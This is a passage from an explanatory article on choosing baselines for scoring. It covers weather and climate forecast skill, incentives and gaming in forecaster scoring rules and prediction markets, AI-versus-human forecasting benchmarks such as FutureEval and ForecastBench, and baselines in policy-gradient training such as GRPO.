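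Changing the baseline reorders the three tasks, but it can't reorder models on the same task, because it rescales all those models' errors in the same way. Someone choosing a model for the 12-month index would pick the same one under either baseline, but the baseline matters for deciding whether that model is worth running.

Persistence was too weak a baseline for the study's forecasts three months ahead. At that range, the latest 3-month value shares no data with the value to forecast, and r is close to zero. Persistence then has about twice the error of climatology, so forecasting the long-run average every month would have an expected skill of about 0.5. The study's highest skill score, 0.439, came from a model at this range that combines many decision trees. That model detected none of the 119 drought months in the test period. Ahnaf and Sarkar conclude that scorers should check detection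 as well as skill.

Climatology can be just as misleading a baseline when conditions change slowly. *Too Rare to Learn* (2026) tests an AI model of the Bay of Bengal during cyclones and reports one-day errors of 0.0929 for climatology, 0.0242 for persistence and 0.0239 for a mixture of the two. The version of the model that received storm data had up to 48% more error than persistence, yet even that error would give it a skill score of about 62% against climatology.

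The correlation usually falls at longer forecast ranges, so the hardest baseline to beat can change within one evaluation. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* reports that AI models built for weather forecasting often do worse than climatology after about 10 days. An evaluation that used only persistence as a baseline could miss this, because persistence is also weak at that range.

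Scorers can also make persistence a stronger baseline by changing what it assumes will stay the same. Solar power output changes with the height of the sun, so repeating an earlier output makes a poor forecast for a different time of day. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) describes "smart persistence", which assumes that cloudiness stays the same and adjusts for the sun's position. A model scored against this baseline gets no credit for predicting changes that come only from the sun's movement.

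### A simple statistical model

The next step up is a small model fitted to past data. For El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, forecasters have used one called ENSO-CLIPER. Lloyd-Hughes et al. (2004) describe it as the best linear combination of persistence, the recent month-to-month trend and climatology. Its developers intended it as a "no skill" control for more sophisticated models.

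ENSO-CLIPER proved hard to beat. Landsea and Knaff (2000) used it to judge real-time forecasts of the very strong El Niño of 1997–98, for which twelve models were available. No model was more accurate than ENSO-CLIPER up to two months ahead. At six to eight months, some models beat it on either the onset or the decay of the event, but none beat it on both. But beating it would not have made a forecast good, because no model, including ENSO-CLIPER, predicted even half of the peak's actual size 6 to 11 months ahead.

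A statistical baseline can also include what the users of a forecast already know. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts of when the monsoon rains will reach Indian farmers. In one region, the historical chance of the rains starting in the week after June 26 is 9%, mainly because they have usually started by then. If they haven't, the chance is 42%. A farmer can see that the rains haven't come, so a forecast that outscores the 9% baseline may tell the farmer nothing new.

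The researchers therefore built a baseline that updates the historical record each week the rains fail to arrive. Their own forecast blends this baseline with two AI weather models. One week ahead, it improved the Brier score by about 25% over the static record but only 15% over the updating one. At longer ranges, an AI model alone scored worse than the updating baseline on some measures, even after the researchers calibrated it. They concluded that AI forecasts at those ranges should be blended before they go to farmers. India's agriculture ministry sent the blended forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025.

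The same correction applies to any question about when something will first happen, such as the first frost of the year. The baseline should reflect that the event hasn't happened yet.

### When the baseline has a bad year

A baseline can follow the same rule every year and still be much more accurate in some years than in others. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on monsoon dates from 2019 to 2024, then added the years 1965 to 1978. The models looked more skillful over the longer period because the error of the baseline, the historical average date, was about a day larger. As a result, most of the models matched or beat the baseline at 16 to 30 days ahead.

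Something similar happened in 2025, when the monsoon stalled for more than two weeks. The blended forecast improved on the static record's Brier score by about 20%, compared with 5–10% over 2000–2024. Aitken and colleagues explain that the forecast was about as accurate as in a typical year, but the static record did badly. Comparisons of skill scores from different periods should therefore include the baseline's raw score.

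The data used as the truth can matter as much as the baseline. *Beyond the record* (2026) compares two-day AI temperature forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. When the truth was the starting data of one of ECMWF's own forecasts, three AI models had 43% to 61% more error than the physics-based system, while a fourth, WN2, had 31% less. WN2's developers had tuned it on that data, and the other three models used a different dataset, which may explain part of the gap. Changing the data used as the truth substantially changed the models' ranking, which changing only the baseline could not have done.

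## Scoring forecasters against one another

Comparing forecasters with one another can show whether one of them knows something the others don't, which a fixed baseline can't do, because whatever they all know raises every score equally and cancels out. But the forecasters' own predictions then also set the baseline, which gives them new ways to raise their scores.

### Peer scores and relative Brier scores

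Metaculus' peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of the other forecasters' log scores. If Alice's log score is higher than Bob's, Bob's is lower than Alice's by the same amount, so the differences cancel across all forecasters and the peer scores on a question sum to zero.

The relative Brier score makes the same kind of comparison using Brier scores. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) uses two versions of it. One subtracts the average of all the forecasters' Brier scores from each forecaster's own score, and the other subtracts the Brier score of the crowd forecast, which combines everyone's forecasts into one, for example by taking their mean or median. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative relative score is good. The examples below instead give the improvement on the baseline, where higher is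 better.

Both scores reward knowing what others don't. Suppose everyone else calls an event a coin flip, while the earlier expert knows it is 80% likely. Against even odds, the expert's forecast earned less than repeating the well-known 95% on an easier question. The expert's expected peer score, however, is about +19 on the harder question and 0 on the easier one, where all the forecasts are the same. The +19 depends on who else answered, and the same forecast would score 0 among experts who also said 80%.

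A forecaster who can't affect the others' reports still does best by reporting honestly, as long as the baseline leaves out the forecaster's own report. Suppose instead that the baseline is the mean of three forecasts, including the forecaster's own, and that the forecaster believes the probability is 80% while the other two average 40%. An honest report has an expected improvement of 0.071, but a report of 70% raises it to 0.080, because it worsens the crowd's expected score more than the forecaster's. In general, the best report moves from the forecaster's belief toward the others' mean by 1/(n + 1) of the gap, where n is the number of forecasters. With 100 forecasters that is only about 1% of the gap, but small groups should leave each forecaster out of their own baseline.

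### Copying the crowd

Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%. A third, who knows nothing about the question, reports their average of 40%. The Brier scores are:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Forecast of 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Average of those two scores | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Report of 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Copier's improvement | **0.04** | **0.04** |

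The copier beats the average score by 0.04 whichever way the question resolves. This advantage equals the variance of the two forecasts, so it grows as the others disagree more. The peer score also rewards copying, giving about +14 if the event happens and +6 if it doesn't. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, in general, under Brier scoring, someone who knows nothing about a question does better by reporting the crowd's average than by skipping the question, unless all the other forecasts are identical.

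Metaculus' crowd forecast, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its average peer score is 14.8 (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*), and it has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Sempere and Lawsen argue that people who copy it make it slower to respond to news because they rarely update their forecasts.

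Using the crowd forecast as the baseline removes the reward, since the report of 40% then scores exactly zero. A developer at Cultivate Labs, whose software runs the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, made this point in a comment on an earlier post that Sempere co-wrote. Someone replied that this baseline also gives no credit for agreeing with a crowd that is right, even though such agreement makes the crowd's forecast harder for later, worse forecasts to move.

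Metaculus keeps the average of the others' scores as its baseline but hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions. Hidden periods reduce copying only "somewhat", as Metaculus put it, because a score averaged over a question's whole life still rewards copying after the reveal. The site also has a "spot" score, usually based only on the forecasts standing when it reveals the Community Prediction, so copying the prediction afterwards can't improve that score.

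### Sham accounts

A forecaster can also lower the baseline by making bad forecasts under other names. Suppose that A says 60%, B says 70%, and nobody else answers except A's sham accounts. A's peer scores are:

| Sham accounts | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| None | −15 | +29 |
| One at 50% | +1 | +3 |
| Two, at 1% and 99% | +115 | +102 |

If the event happens, one sham account at 50% raises A's score from −15 to about +1. If it doesn't happen, the sham account lowers A's score, because B has the worst forecast and the extra account makes it count for less in the baseline. If A believes the event has a 60% chance, adding the account barely changes A's expected score. Two sham accounts at opposite extremes work much better, because one of them is always badly wrong.

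Sempere and Lawsen point out that the trick works best on questions with few forecasters. If 99 people instead of one had said 70%, the two extreme accounts would raise A's score only from −15 to −12 when the event happens. A's best report from the main account is always 60%, so a check for dishonest forecasts on that account would find nothing.

### Skipping questions and keeping quiet

Leaderboards that average relative scores discourage good forecasters from answering questions where they expect to beat the baseline by less than usual. Another comment under the post Sempere co-wrote gives the example of whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. If the crowd says 3% and a forecaster is sure the dam will hold, correcting the crowd earns an improvement of 0.0018 on the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to average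 0.05 or better, so this correction would lower their average, even though the difference between 0% and 3% matters a lot to people living below the dam.

Ranking forecasters by their total score removes this problem, but if the baseline is the average of others' scores, it encourages them to copy the crowd on every question. Sempere and Lawsen suggest averaging over all questions and assigning the crowd's median forecast to anyone who skips one, so skipping has no advantage over copying.

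Relative scores also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. The expert who expected to score +19 when everyone else put the chance at 50% expects 0 after persuading them that it is 80%. According to Sempere and Lawsen, nine of Metaculus' top ten forecasters had each commented on at most 21% of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster told them that they now commented less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. The organizers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress eventually required at least three comments from each participant. These examples are consistent with the incentive, but forecasters may also stay quiet because writing comments takes time.

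Forecasters could also benefit from spreading false information. Sempere and Lawsen found little of this on forecasting sites, where others can often see a forecaster's actual probabilities, but they describe fake polls aimed at users of PredictIt, a betting market. After one such poll, the price of a bet on a US senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63.

To reward sharing information, a sponsor can pay forecasters partly for the accuracy of the crowd forecast. This works only if each forecaster is paid a set amount per point scored. If the sponsor instead divides a fixed prize according to the scores, forecasters again lose money by helping a rival. With direct payment, though, the sponsor can't know the total cost in advance.

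One of the largest distortions in Sempere and Lawsen's study has nothing to do with the baseline. Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's errors over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. The forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event doesn't. These weights depend on the outcome, so they distort forecasts in the same way as dividing by the baseline's error on a single event. The best report is

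0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%.

The answer is still 74% after subtracting the crowd's score. Fixing the weights in advance solves this problem. Metaculus does so by counting the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zeros.

### Prizes for rank

Most contests reward the top few places, which encourages risk-taking. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

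Lichtendahl and Winkler studied this kind of two-person contest in 2007. As Witkowski and colleagues summarize it, each forecaster cares partly about a proper score and partly about beating the other, and the desire to win typically makes their forecasts more extreme than their beliefs. People do act on such incentives. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games said he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

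Sempere and Lawsen estimated how much a forecaster can gain by distorting forecasts. They simulated a contest with five questions about numerical quantities, in which one forecaster knew the true distribution of every answer and competed against 30 others. When this forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting the forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The incentive to distort a single question was much weaker in contests with about ten or more questions.

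In a simulation of ten yes/no questions, the group that most often reached the top five took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Honest forecasters of the same skill reached the top five least often. Even a group with much larger errors did better, because some of its members got lucky.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore use a lottery. For n forecasters and a single event, each one's chance of winning is

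1/n + (1/n) × (R − average R of the others),

where R is a bounded proper score such as 1 minus the Brier score. This is a relative score converted into lottery tickets. In the two-person example, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time with an honest 80%, and 49.4% with a report of 95%. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would also produce valid chances, but the total depends on the outcome, so honesty would no longer be best.

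Keeping forecasters honest with a lottery makes luck matter a lot. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. When there are many events, the researchers instead run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as forecasters don't think information about one event would change their view of another. Sempere and Lawsen note that lotteries also can't help much when people mainly want the status of finishing first, because any published ranking still rewards risk.

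As a compromise, Metaculus gives each forecaster in a tournament a share of the prize money proportional to the square of their total peer score. Forecasters with a negative total earn nothing, and unanswered questions count as zero. Metaculus says that squaring encourages people to answer every question and to start early, and it calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

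The number of questions matters because squaring rewards risk. If the prize is proportional to the squared total, a gamble that adds or subtracts 20 points with equal chance is worth about as much as a certain gain of 8 points to a forecaster whose total is 20, but only 0.2 points to one whose total is 1,000. A forecaster with a large total therefore has little reason to gamble on any one question.

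### Scoring traders against the last price

Some prediction markets score each forecaster against the previous one. Under the market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced, a trader changes the market's current probability and later receives

S(new probability) − S(previous probability),

where S is a proper score. Suppose the market opens at 50%, one trader moves it to 70%, and another moves it to 90%. If the event happens, a log score multiplied by 100 pays them about +34 and +25. The sponsor pays the sum of these, +59, which depends only on the opening and closing probabilities. Copying the current price earns nothing, and neither does repeating information that earlier traders have already used.

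Someone who trades only once can't change the previous price, which is their baseline, so they do best by reporting honestly. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) studies the simplest case where this argument fails: Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Alice's first trade affects what Bob does, and Bob's price becomes the baseline for her second trade.

For example, Alice and Bob each secretly flip a coin, and the market asks whether both landed heads. It opens at 25% and pays improvements in the Brier score. Alice has tails, so she knows that the answer is no. She can:

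- **Trade honestly.** She moves the price to 0% and earns 0.0625.
- **Bluff.** She moves the price to 50%, as if she had heads, and loses 0.1875. If Bob has heads and believes her, he moves the price to 100%, and she earns 1 by correcting it to 0%. If he has tails, he moves it to 0% himself. Her expected total is −0.1875 + 0.5 = 0.3125.

Bluffing earns Alice five times as much as honesty. If she bluffs often, Bob will stop trusting her, but honest trading isn't stable either, because she gains by deceiving him whenever he trusts her.

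Chen and co-authors worked out in 2010 when this problem arises, as *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains. If the traders' information is independent, as with the two coins, honest trading is not an equilibrium, and bluffing can pay. Honest trading is an equilibrium if each trader instead has a separate noisy clue to the same outcome and the errors in the clues are independent, as is roughly true of two unbiased polls of the same election. The traders' information then overlaps, so a trader who waits risks letting someone else collect the reward.

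Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, identify three conditions that together guarantee honest trading, but describe them as hard to meet in practice. They also design markets that keep trading honest without these conditions, and show that any such market exposes its sponsor to a larger possible loss.

### Forecasters who coordinate

Forecasters can improve their combined score under a proper scoring rule by agreeing on what to report. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) consider two people, one who believes an event has a 20% chance and one who believes it has an 80% chance. If both report 50%, their combined Brier score improves from 0.68 to 0.50 whether or not the event happens. As in the copying example, this works because the squared error of the average forecast is lower than the average of the forecasters'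 squared errors.

Under relative scoring, the pair's gain comes from the other forecasters' scores. If two outsiders also answer, and the baseline is the average of the others' Brier scores, the pair gains 0.12 in total and the outsiders lose 0.12. If every forecaster joined the group, it would gain nothing, because there would be no outsiders to lose points. In a large contest, the group's total gain is greatest when it includes half the forecasters.

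The members don't have to know that they belong to a group. Chun and Shachter describe a website that collects people's forecasts and promises to pay each person what their forecast would have earned in the contest. It then enters the average forecast for all of them and keeps the difference. The website is guaranteed a profit whenever its customers disagree, even if it knows nothing about the question.

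The sponsor sees a false consensus. This is harmless if the contest uses the Brier score and the sponsor only wants the average forecast, but it hides how much people disagree and prevents the sponsor from giving better forecasters more weight. Chun and Shachter left open whether any strictly proper method could prevent such deals, but thought it unlikely.

### AI against people

Comparisons between AI and human forecasters depend heavily on which humans and which AI systems take part. FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, compares a team of the best AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters. Its head-to-head score is a peer score with only two participants. A lead of L points therefore means that one team gave the actual outcome e^(L/100) times as much probability as the other, in geometric average. (For numerical questions, this is probability density.)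 Wilson's summer 2026 report lists the professionals' lead in every season so far:

| Season | Professionals' lead per question | Extra probability they gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 12% |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.3% |

The professionals' lead over the bots fell from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. The questions and the bots change every season, so the decline measures how the best available bots have caught up rather than the progress of any particular system.

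The choice of bots also affects how they compare with professionals. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, although the best ten had practically tied with them. Bots' scores against one another are weak evidence of how they compare with people. In Wilson's spring report, the ten best bots had average peer scores between 13 and 19, similar to the Community Prediction's 14.8, but the bots were scored against other bots and the Community Prediction was scored against Metaculus users.

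FutureEval hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't copy them. On its main leaderboard, ForecastBench instead shows forecasters a market price for questions that come from prediction markets, and it treats the market's own Brier score as each question's difficulty. It subtracts this difficulty, so a forecaster earns credit only for being more accurate than the market. The price forecasters see is ten days older than the one in the baseline, so copying it scores slightly below zero before ForecastBench converts scores to its 100-point scale.

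Dominus calculated that copying the displayed price would have scored 70.9 on that scale in August 2026. Three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and Cassi, the AI system that had overtaken them, scored 76.6. ForecastBench also runs its own set of models with and without the price. Without it, their median score was 51.5, barely above the 50 for always saying 50%. With it, their median was 68.1, still below the score for copying the price exactly.

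Much of the skill behind a high score on this leaderboard can therefore come from the market. A second leaderboard withholds the price and estimates each question's difficulty from the forecasters' results, but the institute that runs ForecastBench told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard. Many forecasts on the main leaderboard closely match market prices. Dominus cautions that this doesn't prove copying, since a system could have looked up a live price or reached a similar forecast independently.

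The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the best AI systems with superforecasters. Dominus instead compared each entry with the market and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none were significantly more accurate. Both results can be true. The first matters to someone choosing between superforecasters and an AI system, and the second to someone who can already look up the market price.

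The parity result also depends on when the people made their forecasts. Dominus recounts that Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained that ForecastBench was comparing constantly improving systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The institute has announced that it will update the human side of the comparison with a new round of superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment also objected in *Not So Fast* that an AI system anchored to market prices "will move when the market moves", even when the market is overreacting to news.

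## Choosing a baseline for policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient training uses the advantage to update the policy, which then produces the next actions to be scored. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled action still cancels on average, as it does for forecasters. But a training run takes a limited number of random steps, and the baseline affects which policy they produce.

### Why the average update stays the same

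Let π(a) be the probability that the policy chooses action a, and r(a) the reward for it. For a language model, an action can be a whole answer. Training samples an action from the policy and changes the policy's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α × (r(a) − b) × ∇log π(a),

where α is the step size and b is the baseline. The gradient ∇log π(a) is the direction that makes action a more likely, and a negative advantage reverses it.

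The baseline's contribution to the average update is b times the average of ∇log π(a):

b Σ π(a) ∇log π(a)
= b Σ ∇π(a)
= b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0.

The second line holds because ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a) ÷ π(a). The third holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Moving b outside the sum is valid only if b doesn't depend on which action the policy sampled. It may depend on the prompt, or on other answers sampled independently.

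Subtracting a baseline can make the updates much less noisy. Suppose two actions earn rewards of 101 and 100, the policy chooses each half the time, and its only parameter is the log odds of choosing the better one. Without a baseline, the update before multiplying by the learning rate is +50.5 after the better action and −50 after the worse one, for an average of +0.25. With a baseline of 100.5, the update is +0.25 after either action.

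### The baseline with the least noise

The baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates is

b* = E[r(a) ‖∇log π(a)‖²] ÷ E[‖∇log π(a)‖²].

The baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate is an average reward weighted by the squared length of each action's gradient. It changes at every step, and calculating it requires the gradient's length for each sampled action. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, consider this calculation usually infeasible in complex problems. The ordinary average reward is much easier to estimate, and most training methods use it instead. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, note that the two baselines are the same if the gradient's squared length is uncorrelated with the reward on a given prompt. They defend this assumption by pointing to the success of methods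 that use the average reward.

The two baselines can also be far apart. Suppose that the rewards are 1 and 0 and the policy already chooses the better action 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.9, but b* is only 0.1:

| Baseline | Update after the better action | Update after the worse action | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | 0 | +0.09 |
| b* = 0.1 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
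| Average reward = 0.9 | +0.01 | +0.81 | +0.09 |

Using the average reward as the baseline here makes the updates noisier than using no baseline. The update is tiny when the policy repeats its usual choice and large when it tries the other action. This difference in size is useful for a reason other than reducing noise.

### Equal noise, different results

Chung and colleagues tested baselines on bandit problems, in which a policy repeatedly chooses one of several actions and receives a reward immediately after each choice. They mostly used natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. In these problems, the method divides the advantage by the probability of the sampled action, so rare actions cause large updates.

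Chung and colleagues compared baselines on a problem with three actions that earned 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy initially chose them about 0.6%, 12% and 88% of the time. The variance of the updates is quadratic in the baseline and lowest at b*, so b* − 0.5 and b* + 0.5 produce equally noisy updates. They plotted 15 runs with each. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run ended at the best action, though progress could be slower. Some runs with b* itself also ended at the 0.7 action, while every run that used the average reward as its baseline reached the best action.

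The sign of the advantage explains most of this. An action that earns more than the baseline becomes more likely when the policy samples it, even if a better action exists. Take a policy that now chooses the 0.7 action 90% of the time and the other two 5% each. The advantages are:

| Baseline | Action worth 1 | Action worth 0.7 | Action worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b* = 0.51 | +0.49 | +0.19 | −0.51 |
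| Average reward = 0.68 | +0.32 | +0.02 | −0.68 |
| Fixed at 0.85 | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.85 |

With b*, the policy becomes more likely to choose the 0.7 action each time it samples that action, which happens nine times out of ten. The rare samples of the best action would correct this on average, but a particular run may stop producing them. With a baseline of 0.85, every sample makes the best action more likely, even a sample of the 0.7 action.

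Chung and colleagues proved that, on a three-action problem like this one, natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of converging to a suboptimal policy. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards has higher variance but reaches the best policy with probability 1. Setting such a baseline requires knowing the best action's approximate reward in advance.

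In a problem with two actions, worth 1 and 0, a low baseline does more harm when the step size is larger. With a baseline of −1, the advantages are +2 and +1, so even the action worth 0 becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it. Chung and colleagues did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy ended on the wrong action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have made every update in this problem favor the better action.

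These are failures of natural policy gradient. For the two-action problem, Chung and colleagues prove that plain policy gradient eventually finds the better action, but they saw it stay near the wrong one for a long time when the baseline was negative. They also tested natural policy gradient on a grid of four rooms, with nearby goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 and a distant one worth 1. With a baseline 1 below b*, the policy got stuck and reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, it kept exploring and earned more reward, but it didn't fully settle on the best route.

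### Why the average reward works

As a policy concentrates on one action, the average reward approaches that action's reward, so the advantage of repeating the action shrinks toward zero. In the example above, the advantage is already down to +0.02, so repeating the action only weakly reinforces it.

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, prove that using the average reward as the baseline is enough to make natural policy gradient reach the best policy with probability 1. Without a baseline, the probability of choosing any action outside a few inferior ones can shrink exponentially, so the policy may never sample the best action again. With the average reward as the baseline, no action's probability shrinks faster than about 1/t after t steps, so the policy keeps sampling all of them. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so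 Mei and colleagues conclude that lower variance can't explain the benefit and that the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. Their proof for noisy rewards assumes that the trainer knows the true average reward and sets the step size using the true reward of each action. Real training can only approximate these values.

Experiments with a simulated auction also suggest that large updates are the problem. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained policies to bid in repeated auctions where low bids won nothing. At one learning rate, policies trained without a baseline repeatedly dropped from high rewards, and a learned baseline greatly reduced these drops. At ten times that rate, the baseline no longer prevented failed runs. When the researchers limited the size of each update in the plain policy-gradient method, all three runs at each setting kept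 earning high rewards, with or without a baseline.

### Averaging over a group of answers

GRPO samples a group of G answers to each prompt and uses the mean reward of the whole group as its baseline. A leave-one-out baseline uses the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers instead. Those answers are independent of the one being scored, so this baseline meets the condition in the derivation exactly.

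The group mean doesn't, because it includes the answer's own reward. *Le Critique* (2026) describes the resulting estimate as technically biased. The bias only changes the size of the update, however. If bᵢ is the leave-one-out mean for answer i, the group mean is (rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ) ÷ G, so

rᵢ − group mean = (1 − 1/G)(rᵢ − bᵢ).

In the earlier example of two right answers out of eight, each correct answer had an advantage of +0.75 against the group mean. That is 7/8 of the +0.857 it would have against the mean of the other seven answers, one of which is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that adjusting the learning rate cancels this factor. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, derives the same factor and removes it by using the leave-one-out mean. The leave-one-out mean is the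 better choice if group sizes vary, because the group mean would halve the updates from groups of two but reduce those from groups of 16 by only 6%.

The formula is reassuring only if each reward depends on just one answer. Suppose a developer encourages variety by giving a bonus to both answers in a group of two when they differ. Both rewards rise by the same amount, so subtracting either kind of mean removes the bonus. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that when rewards depend on more than one answer, larger groups don't remove the bias. For one such reward, *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) gives a corrected baseline that works with three or more answers.

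Groups in which every answer gets the same reward cause a more common problem. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. (Many training methods also penalize drifting from a reference model, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that this penalty can still change the policy.) With a solve rate of p, the probability of a unanimous group is

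p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For a problem with a 5% solve rate, the chance of a unanimous group is 66% with eight answers and 4% with 64. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 math problems, using solve rates from 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. They found that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would be unanimous. The model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never, and even the larger groups would give no information for those problems.

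### What small groups get wrong

The mean of a small group can also give a wrong estimate of how hard a problem is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. A mixed group of eight has at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 12.5%. If the true solve rate is 5%, every mixed group makes the problem look easier than it is, and their means average about 15%. Easy problems look harder than they are because a mixed group also has at least one wrong answer.

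For this 5% problem, the average advantages are:

| Answer | Using the true solve rate | In mixed groups | In all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.95 | +0.83 | +0.83 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.044 |

In mixed groups, right answers get too little credit and wrong answers get about three times the proper penalty. But wrong answers in all-wrong groups get no penalty, which makes up for the excess. Averaged over all groups, both advantages are 7/8 of their true values, the same harmless factor as before. Yang and colleagues also say that their result applies only within mixed groups and that the average error over all groups is zero.

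Replacing unanimous groups with groups from new problems doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. But resampling the same problem until it produces a mixed group would give this 5% problem about three times its usual weight.

Zhou and colleagues, who cite Yang and colleagues, analyze the whole update and reach a more reassuring conclusion. The leave-one-out update is correct on average. Its expected squared error is that of an update using the true average reward, plus a term that shrinks with the square of the group size. They consider this extra term negligible for the groups of 64 that GRPO's developers used. However, if the number of answers per step is fixed, larger groups leave room for fewer prompts. According to Zhou and colleagues, the best group size under this tradeoff depends on the model and data but not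 on the length of training.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called HA-DW, which keeps a running estimate of the model's overall solve rate and compares each group's mean with it. HA-DW gives right answers more weight and wrong answers less on problems that look harder than usual, and does the reverse on problems that look easier. Adding it to GRPO raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, from 46.5 to 48.7 on five math benchmarks and from 64.2 to 66.8 on two coding benchmarks. The average improved for all three models and all three training methods the team tested.

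HA-DW deliberately changes how much different answers count, and some of that reweighting may help for reasons other than correcting small-group bias, so these gains don't show that the bias was holding the models back. Using a fixed threshold instead of the running estimate still raised the math average to about 48. Giving right and wrong answers different weights also means a group's advantages no longer add up to zero, which *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) links to changes in how widely the model explores.

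Small groups cause a separate problem when answers can earn partial credit, because the sign of an answer's advantage can depend on which other answers were sampled. If four answers earn 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the mean is 0.375 and the 0.5 answer has a positive advantage. If one of the zeros had been another 1, the mean would be 0.625 and the same answer would have a negative advantage. This can't happen with right-or-wrong rewards, because a right answer never scores below the group mean and a wrong one never scores above it.

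Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, measured these sign flips by comparing small groups with a reference group of 128 answers. They were most common in groups of two and four. Deliberately flipping more signs during training steadily lowered a model's final accuracy, so the errors do cause harm. Kim's remedy is to sample one extra answer and use the group's median as the baseline. The small model Qwen3-1.7B, trained and tested on grade-school math problems, had these accuracies:

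| Answers used for each update | Mean baseline | Median baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.90% | 83.54% |
| 4 | 81.34% | 84.01% |
| 8 | 84.53% | 84.60% |

Using the median as the baseline helps most where the mean is least reliable and makes almost no difference with eight answers. However, a median that includes the answer being scored can change the direction of the average update as well as its size, whereas the group mean changes only the size.

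### What to use and what to watch

The leave-one-out mean is a good default when a trainer can sample several answers to each prompt and each reward depends on one answer. The group mean is equally good if all groups are the same size. If there is only one answer per prompt, a learned value function can estimate the average reward. Le Critique adds that the value function must not see the reward or later parts of the answer it is scoring.

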